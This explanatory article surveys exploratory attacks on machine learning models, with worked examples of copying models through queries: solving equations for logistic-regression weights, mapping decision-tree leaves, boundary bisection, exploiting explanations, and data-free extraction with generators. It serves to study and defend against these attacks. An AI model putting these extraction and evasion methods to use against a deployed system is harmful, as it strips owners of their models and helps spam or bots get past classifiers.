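# Exploratory attacks on machine learning models: copying a model through queries, finding its weak points, and the effect on intellectual property

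## What is an exploratory attack, and what can the attacker see?

An exploratory attack targets a machine learning model that is already in use, without interfering with its training. The attacker sends inputs to the model and uses its answers to work out how it decides. With enough answers, they can train their own model to behave much like the original, and they can search for inputs that the original gets wrong. Researchers developed the idea on spam filters and on intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch network traffic for break-ins. Exploratory attacks now also matter to companies that sell access to a secret model by the query, since every answer can help a customer build a copy.

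### The basic terms, on a toy spam filter

Suppose a spam filter looks at only three words. It adds 3 points for each "sale" in an email and 2 for each "free", subtracts 2 for each "meeting", and blocks the email if the total reaches 3. A program that sorts inputs into classes like this is a classifier. The total is the email's score, and the verdict ("spam" or "not spam") is its label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes, here the word counts that bring the total to 3.

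An advertising email that contains "sale" once scores 3, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" once lowers the score to 1, and the filter lets the email through. A weak point is a region of inputs where a classifier makes errors that an attacker can use. Evasion is rewriting a harmful input so that it passes as harmless.

Real filters learn their points from examples. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as its test case. SpamBayes learns a score for each word from emails already sorted into spam and legitimate. It combines the word scores into one score for the message and compares that with two thresholds to classify the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

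### The taxonomy of 2006

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) is the usual starting point for classifying attacks on machine learning systems. It sorts attacks along three axes, the first of which, influence, separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. A causative attack alters the training process, typically by adding bad examples to the training data. An exploratory attack does not alter training and uses other means, such as probing the model, to discover information about it.

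The second axis is specificity. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack aims to cause any error. Most real attacks fall between the two. The third axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets a harmful input accepted as harmless. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes useless.

The 2010 paper illustrates these categories with spam. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who hopes that the filter will retrain on incoming mail first sends innocent messages made of the same words as the planned advertisement. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer only swaps tell-tale words for rarer synonyms. This attack is targeted if one particular advertisement has to get through and indiscriminate if any of several will do. In an exploratory availability attack, the spammer forges the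 victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and the bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory attacks on the availability of learning systems, and suspected that people who want to disrupt a service have easier ways to do it.

The original scheme had no obvious place for stealing a secret. Copying a model causes no wrong answers by itself, so it violates neither integrity nor availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third kind of harm, for attacks that extract confidential information from the model's responses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still uses roughly this vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is its current taxonomy, and slides by Vassilev list learning a model's parameters under "privacy compromise".

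### Two senses of the term

"Exploratory attack" has two meanings. The broad one covers every attack on a model after training. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a study of one common type of classifier, uses the term for crafting a malicious PDF to get past an existing malware detector. By this definition, a spammer who writes "Sa1e" for "Sale" has carried out an exploratory attack, even without checking whether the message arrived.

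In the narrow sense, an exploratory attack tries to find out how the model works. *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2018) defines an "exploratory (inference) attack" as one that aims to build a classifier that returns nearly the same labels as somebody else's. It treats evasion and the poisoning of training data as separate attacks, which the attacker may launch once the copy exists. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) also lists evasion separately from exploratory attacks. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a 2023 survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, lists "exploratory attack" as one of several names for model stealing, or model extraction.

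*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) uses "exploratory" for all attacks at test time, then describes the most common kind as one in which the attacker submits inputs, watches the outputs and tries to reproduce the model. This suggests how the narrower sense of the word grew out of the broader one.

From here on, "exploratory attack" has the narrow sense but also includes the evasion that results from it. The model under attack is the target, an input sent to it is a query, and the model the attacker trains on the target's answers is the surrogate. In an early example, the 2004 attack "Bayes vs. Bayes", which Barreno and colleagues credit to John Graham-Cumming, the attacker trains a surrogate spam filter on feedback from the target filter, then uses the surrogate to find words that get spam past the target.

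A surrogate can be measured by its accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct, and its fidelity, the share that match the target's. Suppose the target labels ten test emails and gets eight right, so its accuracy is 80%. A surrogate that repeats all ten of the target's labels, including both mistakes, has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A surrogate that gets all ten emails right has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity, so it is a better filter than the first surrogate but a less exact copy. A third surrogate could get eight right but miss two different emails. Its accuracy would then equal the target's, which Oliynyk and colleagues warn can happen by coincidence, but it would agree with the target on only six of the ten emails.

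An attacker who wants a working spam filter without paying for one cares about accuracy, but an attacker looking for weak points needs fidelity, because they want to find the target's mistakes. They can also measure fidelity without knowing which emails are really spam, since the target supplies the labels.

### What the attacker knows, wants and can spend

Researchers describe an attacker by knowledge, goals and resources, and their assumptions differ enough that readers should check them before comparing results. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) assume that the attacker knows only the features, which are the properties of an input that the classifier uses. For a spam filter, these might be the words of an English dictionary, which anybody could guess. The attacker doesn't know the type of classifier, its training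 data or its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, like the 3 points for "sale"). Security researchers call such a target a black box. If the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, the target is a white box, and anything in between is a grey box.

The Berkeley group was more pessimistic and assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard practice in security. In the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who doesn't know what sort of boundary the target uses could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only "a few well-chosen probes". They did not test this argument.

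Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish two goals. The attacker may want to use the copy to avoid the original's fees and daily limits, or may want it to prepare a further attack. For example, the attacker can inspect the copy's parameters, use them to plan an evasion, and then try the result on the target. The attacker in Sethi and Kantardzic has this second goal and also wants a variety of evasions, because a spam message that works will soon be blacklisted if the spammer keeps sending it.

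An attacker's main resource is the query budget, the number of queries they can make before running out of money or time, or being detected. Shi and colleagues worked against DatumBox, a text-analysis service whose free subscription allowed 1,000 calls a day, and they note that a provider may block a user who calls too often. The attacker also has to construct real inputs, a difficulty that abstract treatments tend to leave out. Huang and colleagues point out that a spammer has to submit an email, not a point in the filter's feature space. This is easy when the filter's features are just three words. With more complex features, it can be hard to write an email that lands on the point the attacker wants to test, and for some points no such email may exist.

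### What comes back with each query

How much an attacker can learn from a limited number of queries depends on how much information the interface returns. Some targets leak information even without a query service. For example, a spammer may infer that a message arrived if it doesn't bounce, or if the recipient's mail program fetches an image from the spammer's server. Barreno and colleagues suggest closing such channels but concede that nobody can close all of them.

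An ordinary prediction service returns at least a label. An attacker who knows that the toy filter adds up points might see it pass an email with one "free" and block an email with two. From these labels alone, they can conclude that the word is worth at least half the blocking threshold but less than all of it. To narrow that range, they must send more emails.

If the filter also returns the score, the attacker can learn from one email that "free" is worth 2 points. Attacks on real classifiers also tend to need fewer queries when they can use numerical outputs. In the figures that Oliynyk and colleagues collected, the earliest extraction attack on linear classifiers, which used only labels, needed at least 11 queries per parameter. Attacks that turn numerical outputs into equations and solve them needed 1 to 4. The attacks were not all tested on the same kinds of model, so these figures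 are only a rough guide to how many queries a score saves.

An explanation of the answer can reveal even more. A decision tree classifies an input by running it through a series of tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, which determines the label. Some services have returned an identifier for the leaf along with the label. The attacker can then change one feature at a time, see when the leaf changes, and work out the conditions that lead to each leaf. If every leaf has its own identifier, the copy behaves identically to the original. Labels alone would not allow this, because several leaves can share a label.

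Full text from a language model probably belongs at the top of the ranking. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) lists generated text, along with labels and scores, among the outputs that attackers exploit. One answer can contain hundreds of words of worked reasoning, and a rival laboratory can train its own model on them, a method known as distillation. The ranking is least exact at the top, because a language model has far more to copy than a spam filter, and plain text does not include the probabilities that the model gave to the words it did not output.

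### Why the queries look like ordinary use

Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the attack with a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs, or bots. Older versions asked visitors to decipher distorted letters. The one in the example tracks only the mouse, and a classifier uses the speed of the movement and the time taken to click to predict whether the visitor is human.

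The attacker wants to get a bot past a site's bot-detection model. They guess that click time is one of the model's features, which takes no inside knowledge. They look up a public chart of human reaction times and visit the site repeatedly, varying their click time slightly across the human range. The site accepts some visits and rejects others, and the decision boundary lies between the accepted and rejected click times. The attacker then sets the bot's click time to fall on the accepted side.

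Deployed classifiers use more than two features, and their boundaries are seldom straight lines as in this example, but the defender faces the same difficulty. Each probe reaches a public website through the same channel as any other visit and gets the reply that any visitor would get. Encryption doesn't help, because it keeps outsiders from reading an exchange, and the attacker is a party to this one. A careless attacker might still be detected from the pattern of many probes together. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary could be a sign of systematic probing.

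### Stolen weights and reconstructed data

An intruder who breaks into a company's servers and downloads the weights, the file that holds a neural network's parameters, has the model itself. AISI Japan omits the theft of models through vulnerable network devices from its catalogue because the thief does not interfere with the model's training or manipulate its inputs and outputs. An exploratory attacker usually gets only an approximation of the model, through access that the owner grants to customers. Granting that access makes it harder for the owner to argue that the model is a trade secret, which the law protects only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

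Attacks that seek information about the training data are more closely related, since they can use the same queries. The attacker may want to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training set, for example, or to recover the text of a document. AISI Japan classifies these attacks separately from model extraction, but *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* counts learning the training data as exploratory too. Shi and colleagues overstate the connection when they write that copying a classifier "implicitly steals the underlying training data", because the returned labels let the attacker imitate what the target learned from its data without giving the attacker the data itself. However, someone who knows the decision boundary may be able to infer confidential facts about the training set from it, as Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006.

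## How does an attacker build a copy by testing the target?

An attacker can copy some simple models exactly by treating each answer as an equation and solving for the parameters. This is rarely practical with larger models, so the attacker instead trains a surrogate on the target's answers to approximate it. In either case, the best inputs to send depend on what the target returns and how many queries the attacker can make.

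### Solving for the parameters

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated exact copying on logistic regression, a common classifier that works much like the toy spam filter. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a fixed number, the offset. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which marks the decision boundary.

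The attacker can undo that last step. The natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), known as the log-odds, is equal to the original total. For a model with two features, each answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker chose x₁ and x₂ and received p, so only the two weights and the offset b are unknown. Three queries are enough to find them.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
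|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 |

The first row gives b = −1, and the other two then give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker has the whole model and can calculate its output for any input without sending another query. At (1, 1), for instance, the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the target should return 0.5.

A model with d features has d weights and one offset, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as no equation follows from the others. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for their two-class models and 113 at most, and each copy gave the same label as its target on every input they tested. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set. One of their datasets had nearly 49,000 records and 108 features, so an attacker can copy a logistic regression trained on it with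 109 queries. The attacker can also choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch.

With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker's computer starts from a guess at the parameters and adjusts it until the resulting probabilities match the returned ones, which is much like training a model on the target's answers. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 530 queries gave perfect agreement on the tested inputs, and 265 gave 99.96%. Fewer queries than parameters were enough because each answer contained five probabilities. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to reach about the same level of agreement. For neural networks, the adjustment can also get stuck on parameters that fit the answers fairly well but not exactly.

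The attacker copies a decision tree by changing one feature at a time to map its leaves, because equation solving doesn't work on trees. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence score together as a makeshift identifier for each leaf. Suppose a tree tests an item's size and colour, and sizes 0, 50 and 100 produce three different identifiers. The attacker searches between those sizes for the thresholds, which might be 40 and 60, and then varies the colour.

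These identifiers are not always unique, because two leaves can share a label and a score. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers, and the copy built by the basic attack matched its output on 92% of test inputs. A second version of the attack reached 100% by leaving features blank, which the service allowed. A query with a blank feature stops where the tree tests that feature, so the attacker can map the tree from the top down.

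An attacker who doesn't know what type of model the target is can collect a set of its answers, fit several types of model to most of them, and keep the type that best predicts the rest. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to work out some undocumented features of a commercial service, using only models they had trained in their own accounts.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

If the target returns only labels, the attacker has no probabilities to put into equations but can still locate the decision boundary. The attacker starts with two inputs that get opposite labels and queries the point halfway between them. The midpoint's label differs from that of one of the two inputs, so the boundary lies between the midpoint and that input, and the attacker repeats the step on that half. Each query halves the distance left to search, so ten queries reduce it to 1/1,024 of the original.

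*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes an attack on linear classifiers that uses this kind of search. The attacker starts with one input that the target labels malicious and one that it labels harmless, then changes the features of the first, one at a time, to match the second. At some point the label flips, and the last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.

Suppose the same two-feature model now returns only labels. The input (0, 0) is negative and (3, 0) is positive. The halfway point, x₁ = 1.5, is positive, as is 0.75, but 0.375 is negative, so the boundary lies between 0.375 and 0.75. More halving brings the attacker to 0.5. The attacker then moves one unit past the boundary, to (1.5, 0), and raises x₂ until the label flips back at x₂ = 2. Raising x₂ by two units cancels a one-unit increase in x₁, so the second weight is half the size of the first and has the opposite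 sign.

The attacker now knows the boundary, but not the model's probabilities. Weights of 2 and −1 with an offset of −1 produce the same labels as weights of 20 and −10 with an offset of −10, but the second model's probabilities are much closer to 0 or 1. This difference doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the labels.

When Tramèr and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's search attack on their two-class models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations.

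Bisection also requires features that can take intermediate values, but many spam filters only register whether a word is present. For such filters, Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only in an email whose other words bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such an email amounts to solving the subset sum problem, a well-known hard problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This limits an attacker who wants to copy the complete filter, but a spammer only needs to evade it, and Lowd and Meek gave an efficient method for finding an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes.

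### Learning from explanations

Some services also explain their answers, for example to tell an applicant why a model rejected their loan. One kind of explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with each feature. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p). For the query (0, 0), the two-feature model would return a probability of 0.269 and a gradient of (0.393, −0.197). The attacker divides the gradient by 0.269 × 0.731, or 0.197, and gets the weights 2 and −1. The log-odds give the offset as before, so one query is enough, even with a thousand features.

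A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would have received a different label. If it is the nearest such input, a single explanation reveals the whole boundary of a linear classifier. For the input (0, 0), the nearest point on the boundary is (0.4, −0.2), and the line joining the two meets the boundary at a right angle. The attacker therefore knows one point on the boundary and the boundary's direction.

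The counterfactuals that real systems return aren't always the nearest ones, and many real decision boundaries are curved. The attacker can still add the counterfactuals to the surrogate's training data. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) points out that each counterfactual comes with its own label, so the attacker gets two labelled examples from one query.

Using counterfactuals carelessly can distort the copy. They lie just across the target's decision boundary, while the original queries may lie far from it on the other side, so a surrogate trained on both tends to shift the boundary toward the queries. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes a later attack that reduces this shift. The attacker submits the counterfactual as a new query, receives a second counterfactual, and trains the surrogate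 on both counterfactuals.

Other explanations rate how much each feature contributed to an answer. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) used two common tools for this, LIME and SHAP, to copy relatively simple models trained on six datasets. It needed significantly fewer queries than earlier attacks to make copies of comparable quality.

### Training a surrogate, round by round

A large neural network can have millions of parameters and a boundary too complex to trace with a short series of bisections, so attackers usually copy one by training a surrogate in rounds. The attacker collects a few seed inputs, queries the target with them and trains a first surrogate on the answers. This surrogate will be poor, but it helps the attacker choose the next inputs. The attacker queries the target with those, retrains the surrogate on all the answers, and repeats the process until the budget runs out or the surrogate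 stops improving.

Suppose the surrogate gives one email a 99% probability of being spam and another 52%. The target will probably also label the first as spam, which would teach the attacker little. The second is close to the surrogate's boundary, so the target's label is more likely to shift that boundary. Choosing queries this way is a form of active learning, which companies also use to reduce human labelling. Its weakness is that the attacker may never query a region where the surrogate is confidently wrong.

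Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing queries when the target returns only labels: at random, by line searches for the target's decision boundary, and in rounds near the copy's own boundary. For two-class linear models, the third method matched the target on over 99% of tested inputs after an average of 827 queries, less than half as many as Lowd and Meek's attack needed, though Lowd and Meek's attack was more efficient with larger query budgets. On small neural networks, selecting queries carefully hardly improved on random choice at the budgets they tried, and reaching about 99% agreement took 108,200 queries per model.

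The surrogate also trains faster on probabilities than on labels. A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, while a probability also shows whether the input is close to the boundary (0.51) or far from it (0.99).

### Making new queries from a few seeds

The attacker may start with very few suitable inputs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, copied a classifier of handwritten digits that an online service had trained for them, without seeing its architecture or output probabilities. They began with either 150 images from a standard test set or 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

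They first tried querying with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. They then switched to altering the seed images. For each image, they calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the surrogate's output for the label that the target had assigned. The table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian matrix. They moved every pixel a fixed step in the direction that would raise that output:

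new image = old image + λ × sign(Jacobian entries for the assigned label)

The step size λ was 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The calculation uses only the surrogate's parameters, which the attacker knows, so it requires no queries to the target. The attacker then has the target label the new images, adds them to the old ones and retrains the surrogate. The method follows the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, on the reasoning that the surrogate needs more examples there. It doesn't deliberately look for inputs near the boundary.

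Each round doubled the number of images, so 100 seeds became 6,400 after six rounds. Accuracy rose from 19% to 67% for the surrogate that started from trackpad digits, and from 25% to 81% for the one that started from test images. The target's accuracy was about 95%, but Papernot and colleagues accepted the lower figures because they wanted the surrogate for preparing evasions, which only required a similar boundary.

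Papernot and colleagues limited the number of queries by letting it double for only the first σ rounds and then altering κ randomly chosen images per round. With n seeds and ρ rounds, this reduces the number of queries from n × 2^ρ to n × 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). For example, with 100 seeds, three rounds of doubling followed by three rounds of 400 images each take 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. The researchers report that this did not significantly harm the surrogate's accuracy.

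They also concluded that the surrogate's architecture matters little, so an attacker can pick a standard one for the task. Their figures only partly support this. Across the nine architectures they tried, the share of evasions that also fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%. The largest drop came from removing the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns.

### Using other people's data

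An attacker who can find enough public data doesn't have to make inputs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied image classifiers by querying them with random images from a different distribution than the classifiers' training data. In some settings they needed fewer queries when they chose images by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that they used to favour the kinds of image that had proved useful so far.

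The attack works under conditions that favour the attacker. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes a target that returns a full set of probabilities and does not limit the number of queries, and an attacker who starts from a public model that already recognises images. Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

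How similar the public data must be depends on the task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a classifier that had 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Querying it with CIFAR-100, drawn from the same larger collection of photographs, gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%.

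However, when the target was itself a classifier of house numbers, completely random inputs produced a surrogate with over 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of recognising digits. That can't be the full explanation, since Papernot and colleagues had also tried noise on digits, without success. The difference may be that Papernot's team had only labels and a small query budget. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that random queries can also be enough to copy classifiers built on the language model BERT.

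### Generating queries without any data

For a classifier of rare medical scans or industrial parts, the attacker may find no similar public data. Truong and colleagues dealt with this case by training a second network, a generator, that turns random numbers into images. The target and the surrogate both classify each image. The surrogate's training reduces the disagreement between the two, and the generator's training increases it, so the generator keeps producing images on which the surrogate is still a bad copy. In symbols, with T for the target, S for the surrogate, G for the generator, z for the random numbers and L for the disagreement:

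min over S, max over G, of the average of L(T(G(z)), S(G(z)))

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how a change in the image would change the target's output, but a black box doesn't provide this gradient. The attacker estimates it by altering the image slightly, querying again and comparing the answers, which takes extra queries. Estimating the effect of each of the generator's millions of parameters this way would take far too many. Truong and colleagues and *MAZE* (2020), which developed the same idea at about the same time, therefore estimate gradients only for the image, and the attacker can calculate the rest inside their own generator. *MEGEX* (2021) presents an attack on targets that return gradients as explanations, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate them.

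The measure of disagreement also matters. A common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two sets of probabilities, but its gradient shrinks as the surrogate approaches the target, so the generator has little to learn from. Truong and colleagues convert the probabilities back into the raw scores behind them, much as an attacker on logistic regression recovers the log-odds, and then add up the absolute differences between the two models' scores.

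Their attack used 2 million queries on the house-number classifier and 20 million on CIFAR-10. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that Knockoff Nets needs only thousands. Later methods can work from the target's labels alone, but some still need data. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) criticises a leading one for relying on artificial pictures of random shapes on coloured backgrounds.

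Another problem is that the surrogate's accuracy rises and falls as the generator's images change during the attack. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, point out that an attacker without realistic data cannot tell which version of the surrogate is best. They reduce these swings by training the generator so that its images change less from one round to the next.

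An untrained generator also wastes many early queries because it produces only noise. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) avoids this by using Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator. It searches the images Stable Diffusion can produce for those the target classifies with the least certainty, then queries variations on them. With 2,000 queries, the surrogate agreed with a house-number classifier 52.1% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the search, as the paper defines it, needs the target's probabilities, but the experiments assume a target that returns only labels.

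An attack that uses a ready-made image generator is also only debatably data-free, since the generator has already learned from a huge number of photographs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, used such a generator to make pictures of each class from its name, and trained a surrogate on them before querying the target. The surrogate scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10 before any queries and about 81.5% after 5,000, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the generator. Even 200,000 queries raised its accuracy only to 87.9%, against the target's 93%.

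### Working within a daily limit

The 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used would take almost 55 years at the 1,000 free queries a day that DatumBox allowed. An attacker with one rate-limited account has to choose queries that reveal more about the model, or learn more from the answers they already have.

Shi and colleagues tried the first approach in their attack on DatumBox, which labelled tweets as subjective or objective. For comparison, they first collected labels for 10,000 tweets, which takes ten days, and trained a surrogate on half of them. The surrogate disagreed with the target on about 13% of the remaining tweets.

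They then started again with 100 training tweets and 100 test tweets. They ran further tweets through the surrogate and sent the target only those that scored close to the surrogate's threshold. This took 1,007 more queries, and the whole attack can be completed within two days. The surrogate then disagreed with the target on 19% of the test tweets, compared with 31% when the same number of tweets were chosen at random.

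That advantage amounts to 12 tweets in a test set of 100. Oddly, the surrogate trained on randomly chosen tweets did no better with 1,107 of them than with 324, although 5,000 had reduced the disagreement to 13%. The experiment may therefore overstate how much selection helps.

Soon afterwards, the same group tried to build a surrogate from only 100 labelled tweets. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to imitate those tweets. Unlike the generator of Truong and colleagues, it labels each synthetic example itself and never contacts the target. A surrogate trained on the 100 real examples alone disagreed with the target on 45% of test tweets, not much better than guessing between two labels. Adding 100 synthetic examples reduced the disagreement to 27.4%, close to the 25.8% that the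 group had achieved with 3,000 real examples. With 300 synthetic examples, it rose to 31.8%, probably because some of the generator's labels differed from those the target would have given.

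## How close does the copy come, and what does it cost?

How good a copy has to be depends on what the attacker wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates three goals: accuracy on the task, fidelity to the target's answers, and functional equivalence. Functional equivalence is the hardest because the copy has to match the target on every possible input.

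In the earlier ten-email example, two surrogates were each 80% accurate, but one matched the target on all ten emails and the other on only six. A competitor could use either, but an evader would want the first. Jagielski and Papernot call the competitor's motive theft and the evader's reconnaissance in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*.

Accuracy does put limits on fidelity. If the target errs on a share e₁ of the inputs and the copy on a share e₂, then:

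1 − (e₁ + e₂) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |e₁ − e₂|

Two models that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if neither is a copy of the other. So a fidelity of 90% is impressive only if the target makes many mistakes.

Measured fidelity also depends on the test inputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, points out that a copied decision tree can match its target on ordinary data and still lack branches that no test input reached, so some researchers also test copies on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space.

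### What trained copies achieve

Jagielski and colleagues measured both the accuracy and the fidelity of surrogates for a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate. Their attacker had the target's 50,000 training images but not the labels, and queried the target for labels on a small number of them. In one version, the attacker trained the surrogate only on those labelled images. In the other, the attacker used MixMatch, which also guesses labels for the remaining images and trains on the guesses.

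| Queries | Labelled images only (accuracy / fidelity) | With MixMatch (accuracy / fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.4% / 53.6% | 88.0% / 88.8% |
| 1,000 | 73.5% / 74.0% | 90.6% / 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 86.5% / 87.4% | 93.3% / 94.0% |

With MixMatch, 250 answers from the target model produced a better copy than 4,000 answers without it. Few real attackers will have the target's own training images, though, so these query counts are close to a best case for the attacker.

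The same team also attacked a much larger target, a model with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. They queried it with 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. The correct class was among the best copy's top five guesses 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the target. But the same network reached 93.7% when they trained it on ImageNet's own public labels. Querying the target therefore added about half a percentage point of accuracy and about one point of fidelity. With a tenth of the images, the gain in accuracy was 1.3 points. When good public data exists, a copy's high accuracy may come mostly from that data.

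Training also seems to limit how closely a copy can match its target. A network starts from random parameters and sees its examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different models. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with an attacker who knew every detail of the target's training. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target, and 60.2% of random inputs. Giving the copies the target's random starting point and example order raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations.

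The researchers conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not get beyond about 93.4%. That limit is specific to this task, since their trained copy of a house-number classifier reached 97.6%. The drop on altered images is a greater problem for an attacker trying to evade the target, who will be searching among such images.

### What holds a trained copy back

The case study in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* shows that a copy can be far less accurate than its target when the queries don't resemble the target's data. The target sorted microscope images of tissue into nine classes with 85.72% accuracy. The attacker queried it with everyday photographs and with pictures of a different kind of tissue. According to the survey's text, the copy reached 37.06% accuracy when it learned from the target's probabilities (soft labels) and 40.15% when it learned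 from class labels alone (hard labels).

The survey's own table gives lower figures, 34.69% and 36.32%. The table is probably right, because the next stage of the case study starts from a model with 36.32% accuracy. Either way, the copy's accuracy is well above the 11% expected from random guessing but less than half the target's. The survey describes this as recovering "meaningful functional behavior". A competitor could hardly sell such a model, and without a fidelity figure it is hard to say what an evader could do with it.

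Plain labels did better than probabilities, which is also odd because probabilities contain more information. The same survey lists attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier in which probabilities did clearly better. With public photographs as queries, the copy reached 87.32% with probabilities and 83.51% with labels. With images made by altering a few seeds, the figures were 75.50% and 62.55%. The survey doesn't explain the reversal in its case study. Perhaps the target's probabilities for something like a photograph of a dog are so arbitrary that the copy learns little from matching them. The gap is also small enough that it could be chance, since the survey reports one result per setting.

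An attacker doesn't always need all of the target's probabilities. In the ImageNet attack, a copy made from only the five highest of 1,000 probabilities reached 95.9% fidelity, compared with 96.2% for a copy made from the full list.

The surrogate's capacity matters too. Jagielski and colleagues trained a 50-layer and a 200-layer network on the same 1.3 million answers, and fidelity was 94.6% for the smaller and 96.2% for the larger. Part of that difference isn't due to copying, because the larger network also agreed more with the target when both networks learned from the public labels. Capacity also doesn't explain the much wider spread in published results. Two of the CIFAR-10 attacks that the survey lists used the same pair of architectures for target and copy, but one copy reached 62.73% accuracy and the other 94.86%.

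### What an exact copy costs

An attacker can make a functionally equivalent copy of a simple model with few queries. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression, for example, needs only one query per parameter. Jagielski and colleagues extended direct recovery to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged.

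Take a toy network with one input and one unit:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4)

Suppose a model with one input outputs 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The attacker measures the output and slope at x = 0 and x = 5, which gives two straight lines that meet at x = 2. If a query at x = 2 returns the predicted value, there is very probably only one bend between the two points. The attacker then knows the whole function but not the parameters, because 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) and 6 × max(0, x − 2) produce the same outputs. This is why Jagielski and colleagues treat functional equivalence, rather than identical parameters, as the most an attacker can get from queries.

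A real network has many inputs and many units, and each unit adds its own bend. At each bend, the attacker measures how the slope changes in every input direction, which gives the relative sizes of that unit's weights. The attacker then uses more queries to find the signs, and solves a set of linear equations to recover the output layer.

For a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters, this took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the two models disagreed on two images. Larger networks were harder to copy because a single badly measured weight can spoil the rest of the calculation. The researchers therefore kept the recovered first-layer weights and trained the remaining parameters on the target's answers, which raised the fidelity of their worst copy from 80% to 99.75%. With this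 change, copying a network with 400,000 parameters took about 4.8 million queries, and the copy reached 99.3% fidelity.

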